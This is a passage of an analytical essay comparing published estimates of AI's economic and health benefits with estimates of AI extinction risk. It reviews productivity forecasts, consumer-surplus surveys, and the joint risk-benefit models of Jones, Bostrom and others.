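| Acemoglu | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks | 0.7% in TFP |
| Arnon | AI affects about 9% of GDP, rising later | 1.5% in TFP and GDP |
| Filippucci and colleagues, United States | 30% to 60% of firms use AI intensively | 4% to 14% in labor productivity |
| Anthropic | Everyone adopts AI, which saves 80% of the time | About 20% in labor productivity |
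| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | A 175% boost on every exposed task | About 20% in GDP |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because labor productivity rises more than TFP when firms also buy more equipment. The range is still about as wide, in proportion, as the gap between the extinction risk estimates of the least worried and most worried quarters of AI researchers. But a reader can trace most of the disagreement about benefits to particular inputs, and statisticians will be able to check some of them, such as the share of firms that use AI.

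The total is harder to check. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that AI's gains had become visible. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article republished in The Nightly, counters that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. One year of strong growth can't show whether Acemoglu's estimate or Anthropic's is more accurate.

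*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. This is a fair criticism of how people cite his number, but less so of the paper itself, which says that its result holds as long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper. Arnon also says he doesn't count new products or faster innovation. A formula that multiplies today's tasks by today's savings leaves out any gains from AI speeding up the discovery of new drugs and materials.

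### Models in which growth explodes

Some economists have modeled AI that does research as well as office work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the most dramatic results from these models. In an ordinary economy, more output pays for more machines and laboratories, but the number of researchers grows slowly because the population does. If AI systems can do the research, more output also pays for more of them, and they find better technology, which raises output again. In models that Trammell and Korinek reviewed in 2023, this feedback can make the growth rate keep rising.

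In a 2024 model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all work, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. At 18% a year, output doubles about every four years, compared with every 28 years at 2.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

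The main reason to doubt such models is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and further improvement in those nine steps cannot shorten it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by the economist Charles Jones on such bottlenecks, but also a 2026 model in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Which view is right depends on whether AI eventually takes over the slow steps too. In slides for the same webinar, Bloom noted that the two cases would be difficult to tell apart for many years.

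The steps in these models are clear, but their key inputs are assumptions because nobody has observed the AI they describe. Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% is also a personal judgment, with no more of a record to support it than an estimate of extinction has.

### Asking economists for forecasts

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts by the hour and offered prizes for well-argued answers. About 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed the survey. To compensate for the low response, they gave more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience, but nobody knows whether the people who declined had different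 views about AI.

Participants first forecast US growth without any special assumption about AI. The median forecast in every group was close to 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with a recent rate of 2.4%. For the late 2040s, the economists' median stayed at 2.5% and the AI experts' median rose to 3.0%.

They then gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and does so as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under this scenario was 3.5% a year, with an 80% interval from 1.0% to 7.0%. The superforecasters' median was 4.0%, the public's 4.5% and the AI experts' 5.3%.

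Compounded to 2050, the difference of one percentage point in annual growth is large. The economists' median forecasts imply annual US output of $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion when no scenario is assumed. This is unusually close to a benefit estimate with a probability attached, namely a 14% chance of an extra $11 trillion a year. The comparison is imprecise because the $43.7 trillion already allows for some chance of rapid progress.

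Even with machines that outperform people at most things, the economists expect surprisingly low growth of 3.5%, less than the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. They explained that firms took decades to make good use of electricity and computers, that power plants and data centers take years to build, and that an aging population and trade wars will hold growth back. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not settle most of the dispute over its benefits.

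Some participants also counted war, social collapse and existential risk among the things that could reduce growth in the rapid scenario, so their forecasts already account for some possible harm. Treating 3.5% as the benefit of safe AI and then subtracting the risk of catastrophe would count some of that risk twice.

In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says "there has been little work" on systematically asking experts how they expect AI to affect the economy. That supports the claim that benefit estimates are scarce, but only for estimates elicited from experts, because the same paper reviews a long list of calculations and models by economists.

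### What GDP leaves out

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly, however useful it is. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?* that GDP can even rise after a disaster, because repairs cost money.

Economists can estimate the value of free services as *consumer surplus*, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused each amount to estimate how much the average user would need, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from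 $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen reports $183 billion for July 2026. The latest growth came from an increase in users, as the value per user had fallen slightly.

The median user would have given up chatbots for about $11, so most of the total comes from a minority who value them very highly. The total would be higher if offers had not been limited to $500, which 12% of respondents refused. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to give chatbots up.

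A tool's value to its user can also differ from its value to everyone. aleximas describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming tool with AI's help scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those who learned without it scored 67%. An engineer might pay well for help that leaves her less skilled. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues acknowledge that they count neither such losses nor any change in the rate of scientific discovery. Their $172 billion is a fairly careful estimate of what today's chatbots are worth to Americans who use them. It is only about 0.6% of US GDP, and it does not measure what a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth.

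Researchers have measured health gains directly in a few places. In the Swedish MASAI trial, also in aleximas's review, 105,934 women received either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI support. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which the first screening may have missed, numbered 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

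This is about as good as evidence of a benefit gets, but it isn't an estimate of lives saved. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow the women for years, because some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous and doctors might have caught others in time anyway. To express the benefit in money, they would also need a value for each year of life. GDP includes spending on screening, which could fall if radiologists do less work, but not the years of life gained.

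The value of new knowledge is even harder to estimate. GDP includes a laboratory's costs and the later sales of a drug, but not the value of a discovery that everyone can use for free. Economists in the Karger survey thought that faster research was AI's most promising route to higher growth, yet the scaling calculations mostly leave it out. In one estimate from aleximas's review, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new book titles tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell, and calculated that readers could eventually gain 25–50% in consumer surplus from the wider choice. That is the benefit of having more books to choose from, which is very different from the value of a scientific breakthrough.

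GDP also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. If AI raises shareholders' income by $2 billion and lowers truck drivers' wages by $1 billion, GDP rises by $1 billion, though most people would say a dollar matters more to the driver. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from about 71% in 2023. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for around 10 million of the lost jobs. The same $11 trillion increase in annual output could therefore come with large losses for many people, or with more leisure if governments share the income.

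### Where the estimates run out

Economists have measured the savings, sales, consumer surplus and some medical results from the AI systems people use now, often more rigorously than anyone has estimated the risk of catastrophe. It is therefore wrong to say in general that AI's benefits go unquantified.

There are far fewer estimates for transformative AI. Karger and colleagues give both a probability and a growth rate for a world with extremely capable machines, and the explosive-growth models give rates far above any in history. The weakness of both is that they estimate output. Amodei's essay is mostly about the end of diseases, longer lives and better mental health, and a reader can't tell from a growth rate of 3.5%, or even 18%, how much of that would happen or what it would be worth.

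The first premise of the argument about bias therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that published probabilities of extinction far outnumber published estimates of how much better human lives would be if transformative AI went well. Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom do try to value those lives, because their models compare the benefits with the chance that everyone dies.

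## Models that weigh AI's benefits against extinction

A *joint model* is a calculation that includes both the benefits of advanced AI and the chance that it causes extinction. It has to express both in the same unit. Charles Jones converts them into years of consumption, and Nick Bostrom counts years of life.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can use an AI for as long as it likes. In each year of use, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c to c × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that if people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption forever.

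Suppose this society is considering one more year of use. It would gain an increase of g in the consumption of every future year, but run a risk δ of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the expected loss is δ × v and the gain is g. Society should therefore continue while δ × v is smaller than g, and stop when

v = g/δ

The size of the population and the weight given to the future don't matter here, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

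To estimate v, Jones starts from a standard American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have better lives to lose and an extra dollar is worth less to them.

How fast v rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often start with *log utility*, which means every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Under log utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7.

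Jones first tries g = 10% and δ = 1%, so that g/δ is 10. Society should keep the AI on until v rises from 6 to 10, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption and 40 years of use. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so a society with log utility would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

He then doubles δ to 2%, which lowers g/δ to 5. This is below today's v of 6, so society should switch the AI off at once. As δ rises from 1% to 2%, the accepted risk shrinks steadily. At δ = 1.5%, for example, the formula gives about seven years of use and a total risk of nearly 10%.

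Halving g to 5% while leaving δ at 1% also makes the ratio 5, and society again stops at once, because only the ratio matters. A person who believes AI will bring half as much growth should therefore be exactly as cautious as a person who believes it is twice as dangerous. Whether the annual risk is 1% or 2% gets far more attention than whether growth would be 5% or 10%, but the two questions matter equally in this model.

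Jones doesn't estimate either input. He says that his two risk values are "completely made up", and he picks 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, well above the 2% or so that the United States has averaged for 150 years. At 10% growth, the break-even risk is one sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% a year. If AI adds only the one percentage point of growth that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected from rapid AI progress, the break-even risk falls to roughly 0.17% a year.

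### More money or longer lives

Log utility has some odd implications. If the annual extinction risk were only 0.5%, society would leave the AI on for 140 years, until people were about a million times richer, and accept a total risk of 50%. A safer AI would thus justify taking a larger total risk. Jones also shows that under log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

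Many economists therefore assume that extra consumption loses its value faster. A risk-aversion parameter measures how fast, with 1 corresponding to log utility. When the parameter is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If death counts as 0 and a year of average American life today as 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth could make life only a sixth better. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, society then runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction, and it accepts a 2% risk when the parameter is 3.

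harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. Jones's formula would then give about eight years of use and an 8% risk. The answer therefore runs from 2% to 33% without any change in what anyone believes about AI.

Jones's second model is closer to the decision people usually have in mind. Society either deploys the AI permanently or never does, and all the danger comes at deployment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on what the AI would achieve.

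| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the answer, while halving the death rate changes it enormously. This is because extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, which doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction, since both affect how many years people live.

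In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%. For someone with a risk aversion of 2, that is twice the acceptable level in the table if AI makes people rich, but only a third of the acceptable level if AI also doubles their life expectancy. The 10% estimate is therefore not enough to decide whether to go ahead, and better evidence about the risk might not be enough either. The decision also depends on how much longer people would live, which is an assumption in Jones's model.

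Part of the effect comes from how Jones adds up welfare. He counts the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so a lower death rate also helps by making the future population larger. At a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, giving the future more weight instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

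harsimony tested this by letting AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. Society would accept a 52% risk if each additional person counted as much as the last, 36% if additional people counted for less on a logarithmic scale, and 8% if their value fell off faster still. A reader who doubts that creating more people is a benefit should discount Jones's higher figures accordingly.

Jones's first model assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is on, which makes the AI look better than it should. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) lets the economy grow by 2% a year after society switches the AI off. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth while the AI is on and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best length of time to use the AI drops from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction drops from about 31% to 14%.

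Houlden also considers pausing first to make the AI safer. In one example, AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause cuts the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and society either cares a lot about the future or gets the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of added safety.

Another table showed the best length of pause, but an error in its code produced a local optimum instead of the best overall answer. Houlden added a correction in August 2025, and under the new code pauses are worthwhile in some additional cases. The correction reflects fairly well on the method, since nobody could check a probability quoted in a newspaper for a comparable mistake.

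### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves money out and asks whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would lengthen the lives of people already alive. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so he does not consider a world without superintelligence a safe alternative.

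His simplest model takes three lines. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, they have L years left. If it fails, which happens with probability p, everyone dies immediately. A launch therefore gives an average of (1 − p) × L years, and it beats 40 years whenever

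p < 1 − 40/L

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Bostrom's main value for L is 1,400 years, which gives a break-even risk of 97%. He gets this figure for L by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, L would be 60 and the break-even risk would be 33%. With two extra years, it would be about 5%.

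Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is fair if superintelligence can stop aging, but a skeptic would mostly dispute whether it can and how soon billions of people would get the treatment. Bostrom gives no probability for this. His 97% is a benefit estimate expressed as a risk, so it is only as reliable as the 1,400-year figure it is based on.

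In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching AI now and never launching it. In later models, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer, but about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting and misses the long life that AI might have brought.

Solving Bostrom's equations gives a simple rule. If m is today's annual death rate, n the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

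(m − n)/(m + r)

Under this rule, the starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept in the end. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk falls to 32%. That takes almost nine years if the risk starts at 50%, but if it starts at 20%, they should launch immediately. If research removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold drops to about 10%, because waiting reduces the risk much faster.

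Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, so that a year of life counts for less the further off it is. This lowers the value of a 1,400-year life. He also considers the case where life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which increases the loss from waiting. The following table applies his assumptions to an AI that starts with a 50% risk and gets 5% safer each year.

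| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 32% | 9 years |
| 3% discount rate added | 23% | 15 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 37% | 6 years |

Making life after launch a thousand times better would change the waits only slightly more than making it twice as good, because once the future is that good, almost all that matters is the chance of living to see it. The waits become somewhat longer when Bostrom allows for people who would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan.

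A more elaborate version of Bostrom's model separates the years before the AI exists from any pause between building and releasing it. He assumes that safety improves fastest in the first weeks and months after the AI is built, because researchers can then test it. He often finds that developers should build it quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The developers begin by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a safety test each time research has reduced the danger by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

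### What Bostrom leaves out

Bostrom takes a *person-affecting view*, judging a choice by its effects on people who already exist, not on people who might exist later. On this view, human extinction counts only as the early deaths of about eight billion people. If future generations also matter, a 97% risk of extinction would be much harder to justify.

Even a small concern for them changes the result. In the case with a 50% starting risk and safety progress alone, the best launch date gives people alive today an average of about 774 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

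In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this restriction astonishing from Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to found longtermism, the idea that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. He also objects that Bostrom counts years of life and their quality but mostly ignores what people want. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

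The point about consent holds even if you accept all of Bostrom's numbers. A surgeon who is right about the odds still has to ask the patient. Here the patients are eight billion people, and those who refuse would undergo the operation too. Häggström is only guessing what people would say, but a survey could test his guess.

He is also annoyed that Bostrom can deny having recommended anything. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong or do good. But he closes with a slogan about moving quickly, which readers will remember.

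Bostrom has replied to similar complaints from other readers. He said that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position, but that it may be part of a better, more complicated view, so it is useful to know what it implies. His earlier papers, he noted, worked through the opposite view in the same way. He also argued that voters and governments come closer to caring about existing citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but they still fall well short of caring *only* about people who exist now. For example, governments plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous long after every current voter has died.

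An average also doesn't necessarily show who receives the extra years. If only 3% of people live 1,400 years and the rest still live 40, the average is about 81 years, and the formula gives a break-even risk of 50%. At that risk, 97% of humanity would face an even chance of dying immediately and gain no extra years if they survived. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. But this assumes they would get the treatment, and he says that whether some countries or individuals would benefit more than others is outside his paper's scope.

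In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no one to carry on. When a reader pointed this out, Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to regard deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are identical. Jones admits that his own model has the same weakness, and says that treating the two kinds of risk differently could lead to more cautious limits.

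Bostrom also gives no probability for a breakthrough against aging without superintelligence. He shows what would happen if death rates fell sharply before launch, and he agrees that such a breakthrough could make it sensible to wait as long as 50 years. In replies to readers, he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and acknowledged that he had no numbers to offer.

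This omission hardly affects the simplest model, where doubling people's remaining years from 40 to 80 lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 94%. It affects timing much more. People with 80 years left can wait longer, and in the example with 5% annual safety progress, the acceptable risk at launch drops from 32% to 18%. The benefit of superintelligence is whatever it adds to the medicine people would have had anyway, so the omission is an example of the familiar counterfactual baseline problem.

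### A decision that needs no benefit estimate

Two years after his first paper, Jones assumed in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that companies will build advanced AI, and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. This question is easier than his first because society gets the benefits of AI whether or not it pays for safety, so he doesn't need to know how large those benefits are.

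Jones values a typical American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. He takes the risk of extinction to be 1%, and assumes that spending 1% more on safety lowers that risk by at least 0.01% of its size, a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying these numbers (0.01 × 1% × 180), he concludes that it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of national income on reducing the risk. A fuller version of the model gives 15.8%, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. These figures do not include the value of future generations.

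For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. His weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk from AI. He finds that spending isn't worthwhile if that risk is very low and money does little to reduce it.

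If AI makes people richer, their lives become more valuable and society should pay even more to protect them. Jones can leave this effect out because it only strengthens his conclusion. It can be reasonable to estimate the catastrophe and not the benefits when deciding how much to spend on safety research, but deciding whether to build the AI at all requires estimating both.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) covers both whether to build advanced AI and how much to spend on making it safer. It compares a future in which a friendly AI runs a fully automated economy for humanity's benefit with futures in which an AI takes control and people die out, immediately or later. In the good future, growth could approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20–30% a year, which is two to three times the rate Jones assumed. Growiec and Prettner still find that a society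 with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to build such an AI if it couldn't remove the danger completely.

Growiec and Prettner find that the gains from AI could outweigh the risk of extinction only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. Even then, they find that society would pay a great deal to make the AI safer. If well-being has a ceiling, their optimism about growth makes little difference, for the same reason that infinite consumption made little difference in Jones's model. They also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk would be higher than the one they study. Bostrom is much more willing to take risks than they are, mainly because he assumes enormous gains in lifespan and counts only people who are alive now.

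### Do catastrophe estimates outnumber benefit estimates?

The table below applies the five tests of rigor to one survey, one chain of steps, one set of economic forecasts and two joint models.

| Estimate | Defined outcome | Stated baseline | Visible steps | Reported uncertainty | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of AI authors | Partly, since it combines extinction with disempowerment | No | No | Partly, through the spread of answers | No |
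| Carlsmith | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, until Bates added distributions | Partly |
| Karger and colleagues | Yes, for economic output | Partly, since it already includes some rapid progress | Partly, through the forecasters' reasons | Yes | Partly, from 2030 |
| Jones, 2023 | Yes | Yes, in the second model | Yes | Partly, through alternative values without probabilities | No |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes, 40 more years of life | Yes | Partly, through alternative values without probabilities | No |

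Jones and Bostrom score better than the survey on outcome, baseline and steps, but no better on uncertainty or checking. They score well partly because they assume the numbers that are hardest to estimate. A model can define its outcome, state its baseline and show every step even if its author made up the growth rate or lifespan that decides the answer. Karger and colleagues show their steps less clearly, but they asked people who know the subject what they expect.

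The narrowed first premise of the argument about bias is that published probabilities of extinction outnumber published estimates of how much better human lives would be if transformative AI went well. The joint models don't refute this, because Jones and Bostrom calculate what risk a given benefit would justify and never estimate how large the benefit will be. Nobody in this literature has produced an estimate of benefits comparable to the 10% from the survey of AI researchers, such as a median forecast of how many years of healthy life AI will add.

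A full count of catastrophe and benefit estimates would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Partial lists, such as AI Impacts' table and a chart of p(doom) figures in which harsimony found a median of 25%, leave out benefits and may contain repeats or numbers people made up on the spot. They can't support a ratio of, say, ten catastrophe estimates to one benefit estimate.

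AI catastrophe has therefore probably been estimated more often than AI's benefits, although the size of the gap is unknown. But most of the catastrophe estimates are less rigorous than the few attempts to put a value on the benefits.

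## Why benefits are harder to count than a catastrophe

An obvious explanation for the gap is that extinction is easier to put a number on than a better life. Either somebody is alive in 2100 or nobody is, so a forecaster can express most of what they expect with a single probability. But "AI will improve health" could mean a slightly better cancer test in rich countries in 2045 or a cure for malaria in 2030. To cover these possibilities, a forecaster needs a probability for each size of benefit and a common unit for adding them up.

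Even when a benefit is measured in lives saved, its size depends on whether we count lives or years of life. A treatment that saves a million people aged 80 might give each of them eight more years. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each death averted by childhood vaccines brought an average of 66 years of full health. Saving a million lives can therefore add eight million years or 66 million, depending on who is saved.

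### What a faster cure is worth

Suppose AI finds a treatment that saves one million lives a year, and other researchers would have found the same treatment five years later. Over 50 years the treatment saves 50 million lives, but AI deserves credit for only about five million of them, because the other researchers would have saved everyone from the sixth year on.

The others might not have succeeded. Suppose, for simplicity, that they either find the treatment after a fixed delay or don't find it within the 50 years. AI's expected credit, in millions of lives, is then the delay in years times the chance that the others succeed, plus 50 times the chance that they don't.

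| Head start from AI | Others certain to find it | 90% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 million | 5.9 million | 25.5 million |
| 5 years | 5 million | 9.5 million | 27.5 million |
| 20 years | 20 million | 23 million | 35 million |

With a five-year head start, a 10% chance that nobody else finds the treatment almost doubles AI's credit. When that chance is 50%, AI's credit is about the same whether the head start is one year or five. The total also depends on how long the treatment stays useful. If a better drug replaces it after 20 years, the 9.5 million in the table falls to 6.5 million.

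A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to know what others would have found. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI had found an unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and chose 20 leads from more than 200,000 genes. That work would have taken an expert weeks or months.

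Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years. They hadn't published, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier published work on the system.

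Whoever is right about the training data, if Mestre's team was close to publishing, Claude brought the discovery forward by perhaps a year or less. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, so the benefit of each year gained is also uncertain.

### Sharing the credit and adding it up

AI will usually be one input among many. Suppose the new treatment also needed a hospital trial, and that it would have arrived five years later if either the AI or the trial had been missing. Without the AI, five million more people would have died, and the same is true of the trial. Adding the two figures gives ten million lives saved, when having the treatment five years earlier saved only five million.

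Splitting the credit equally would credit the AI with saving 2.5 million lives, though no fact about the world makes an equal split correct. A government deciding whether to allow the AI needs to know how many fewer lives would be saved without it, not how to split the credit. Assuming the hospitals carry on as planned, that number is five million.

Double counting across sectors makes benefits harder to add up. If AI saves a drug company $1 billion and the company passes those savings on to hospitals through lower prices, the hospitals will report savings of $1 billion too. A report that adds up gains by sector would then count the same $1 billion twice. It can also count the same person twice, if AI saves them from a heart attack at 70 and from cancer at 75.

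Adding up separate estimates of benefits can understate the total. In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) estimated that gains in American longevity after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of GDP. They point out that progress against heart disease makes progress against cancer more valuable, because more people live long enough to benefit from it. If AI helped against many diseases at once, valuing each cure as though the others didn't exist would leave out this added value.

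### Benefits that depend on survival

Suppose the AI that brings the treatment five years early also carries a one-time risk of killing all eight billion people, in which case the treatment would save no one. If every death counts equally, the break-even risk is about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. Crediting AI with all 50 million lives raises the break-even risk only to 0.6%. At the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gives, AI would have to prevent nearly 900 million deaths to break even. A single cure won't do that, which is why Bostrom's 2026 model relies on much longer lives for almost everyone.

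A forecaster also can't just multiply the expected benefit by the chance of survival, because the most useful AI may also be the most dangerous. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, AI has limited abilities, brings one unit of benefit and poses no danger. In the other, it brings 100 units but has a 20% chance of killing everyone first. Multiplying the average benefit of 50.5 by the average survival chance of 90% gives about 45 units. The correct figure is 40.5, because the only dangerous future is also the one with nearly all the benefit.

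Bringing progress forward could even do harm without changing the probability of extinction. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers what would happen if all progress, including technology and moral norms, arrived a year early. If humanity had four years left and life improved each year, scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total would be 10. With progress a year ahead, the scores would be 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, if an asteroid ended humanity on a fixed date. But if a deadly invention ended humanity, it would also arrive a year early, leaving only 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9.

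Forethought argues that the usual case for faster progress leaves out the question of how humanity ends. It doesn't try to say which ending is more likely, or claim that progress is bad. The calculations in this example follow a method that the philosopher Toby Ord uses in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* to compare very different actions. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and measures an action's worth by the area between the curve without the action and the curve with it. This puts an earlier cure and a lower risk of extinction in the same unit, but someone still has to estimate the curves.

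### Catastrophe estimates have the same problems

Most of the difficulties in counting benefits also apply to catastrophe, so they support the explanation less than they seem to. AI's effect on the risk of extinction is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century with AI and would have had a 2% chance without it, AI adds eight percentage points. If the chance without AI would have been 12%, because of dangers that AI helps to prevent, AI lowers the risk by two points. Published estimates rarely include the figure for a world without AI.

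Engineered viruses are probably the best-studied of the other dangers. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts from the same persuasion tournament that produced the extinction estimates for AI. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave about 10%. These forecasts suggest that a world without AI would still carry some risk, but they can't serve as the missing baseline, because they concern a disaster far short of extinction and the question didn't rule out advanced AI.

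Pandemics raise the attribution problem too. Clancy expects language models to lower some barriers to making bioweapons, and also considers that AI might produce defenses against them. If a terrorist kills millions with a virus that an AI helped design, the attack required advances in both biology and AI, just as the cure required both the AI and the hospital trial.

Surveys avoid this problem by leaving respondents to decide what to attribute to AI. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI *causes* extinction, each researcher had to decide what counts as a cause, and nobody knows how they decided. A survey could just as easily ask how many deaths AI will prevent by 2050 and let respondents estimate how many people would have died without it. The answers would be rough, like those about extinction.

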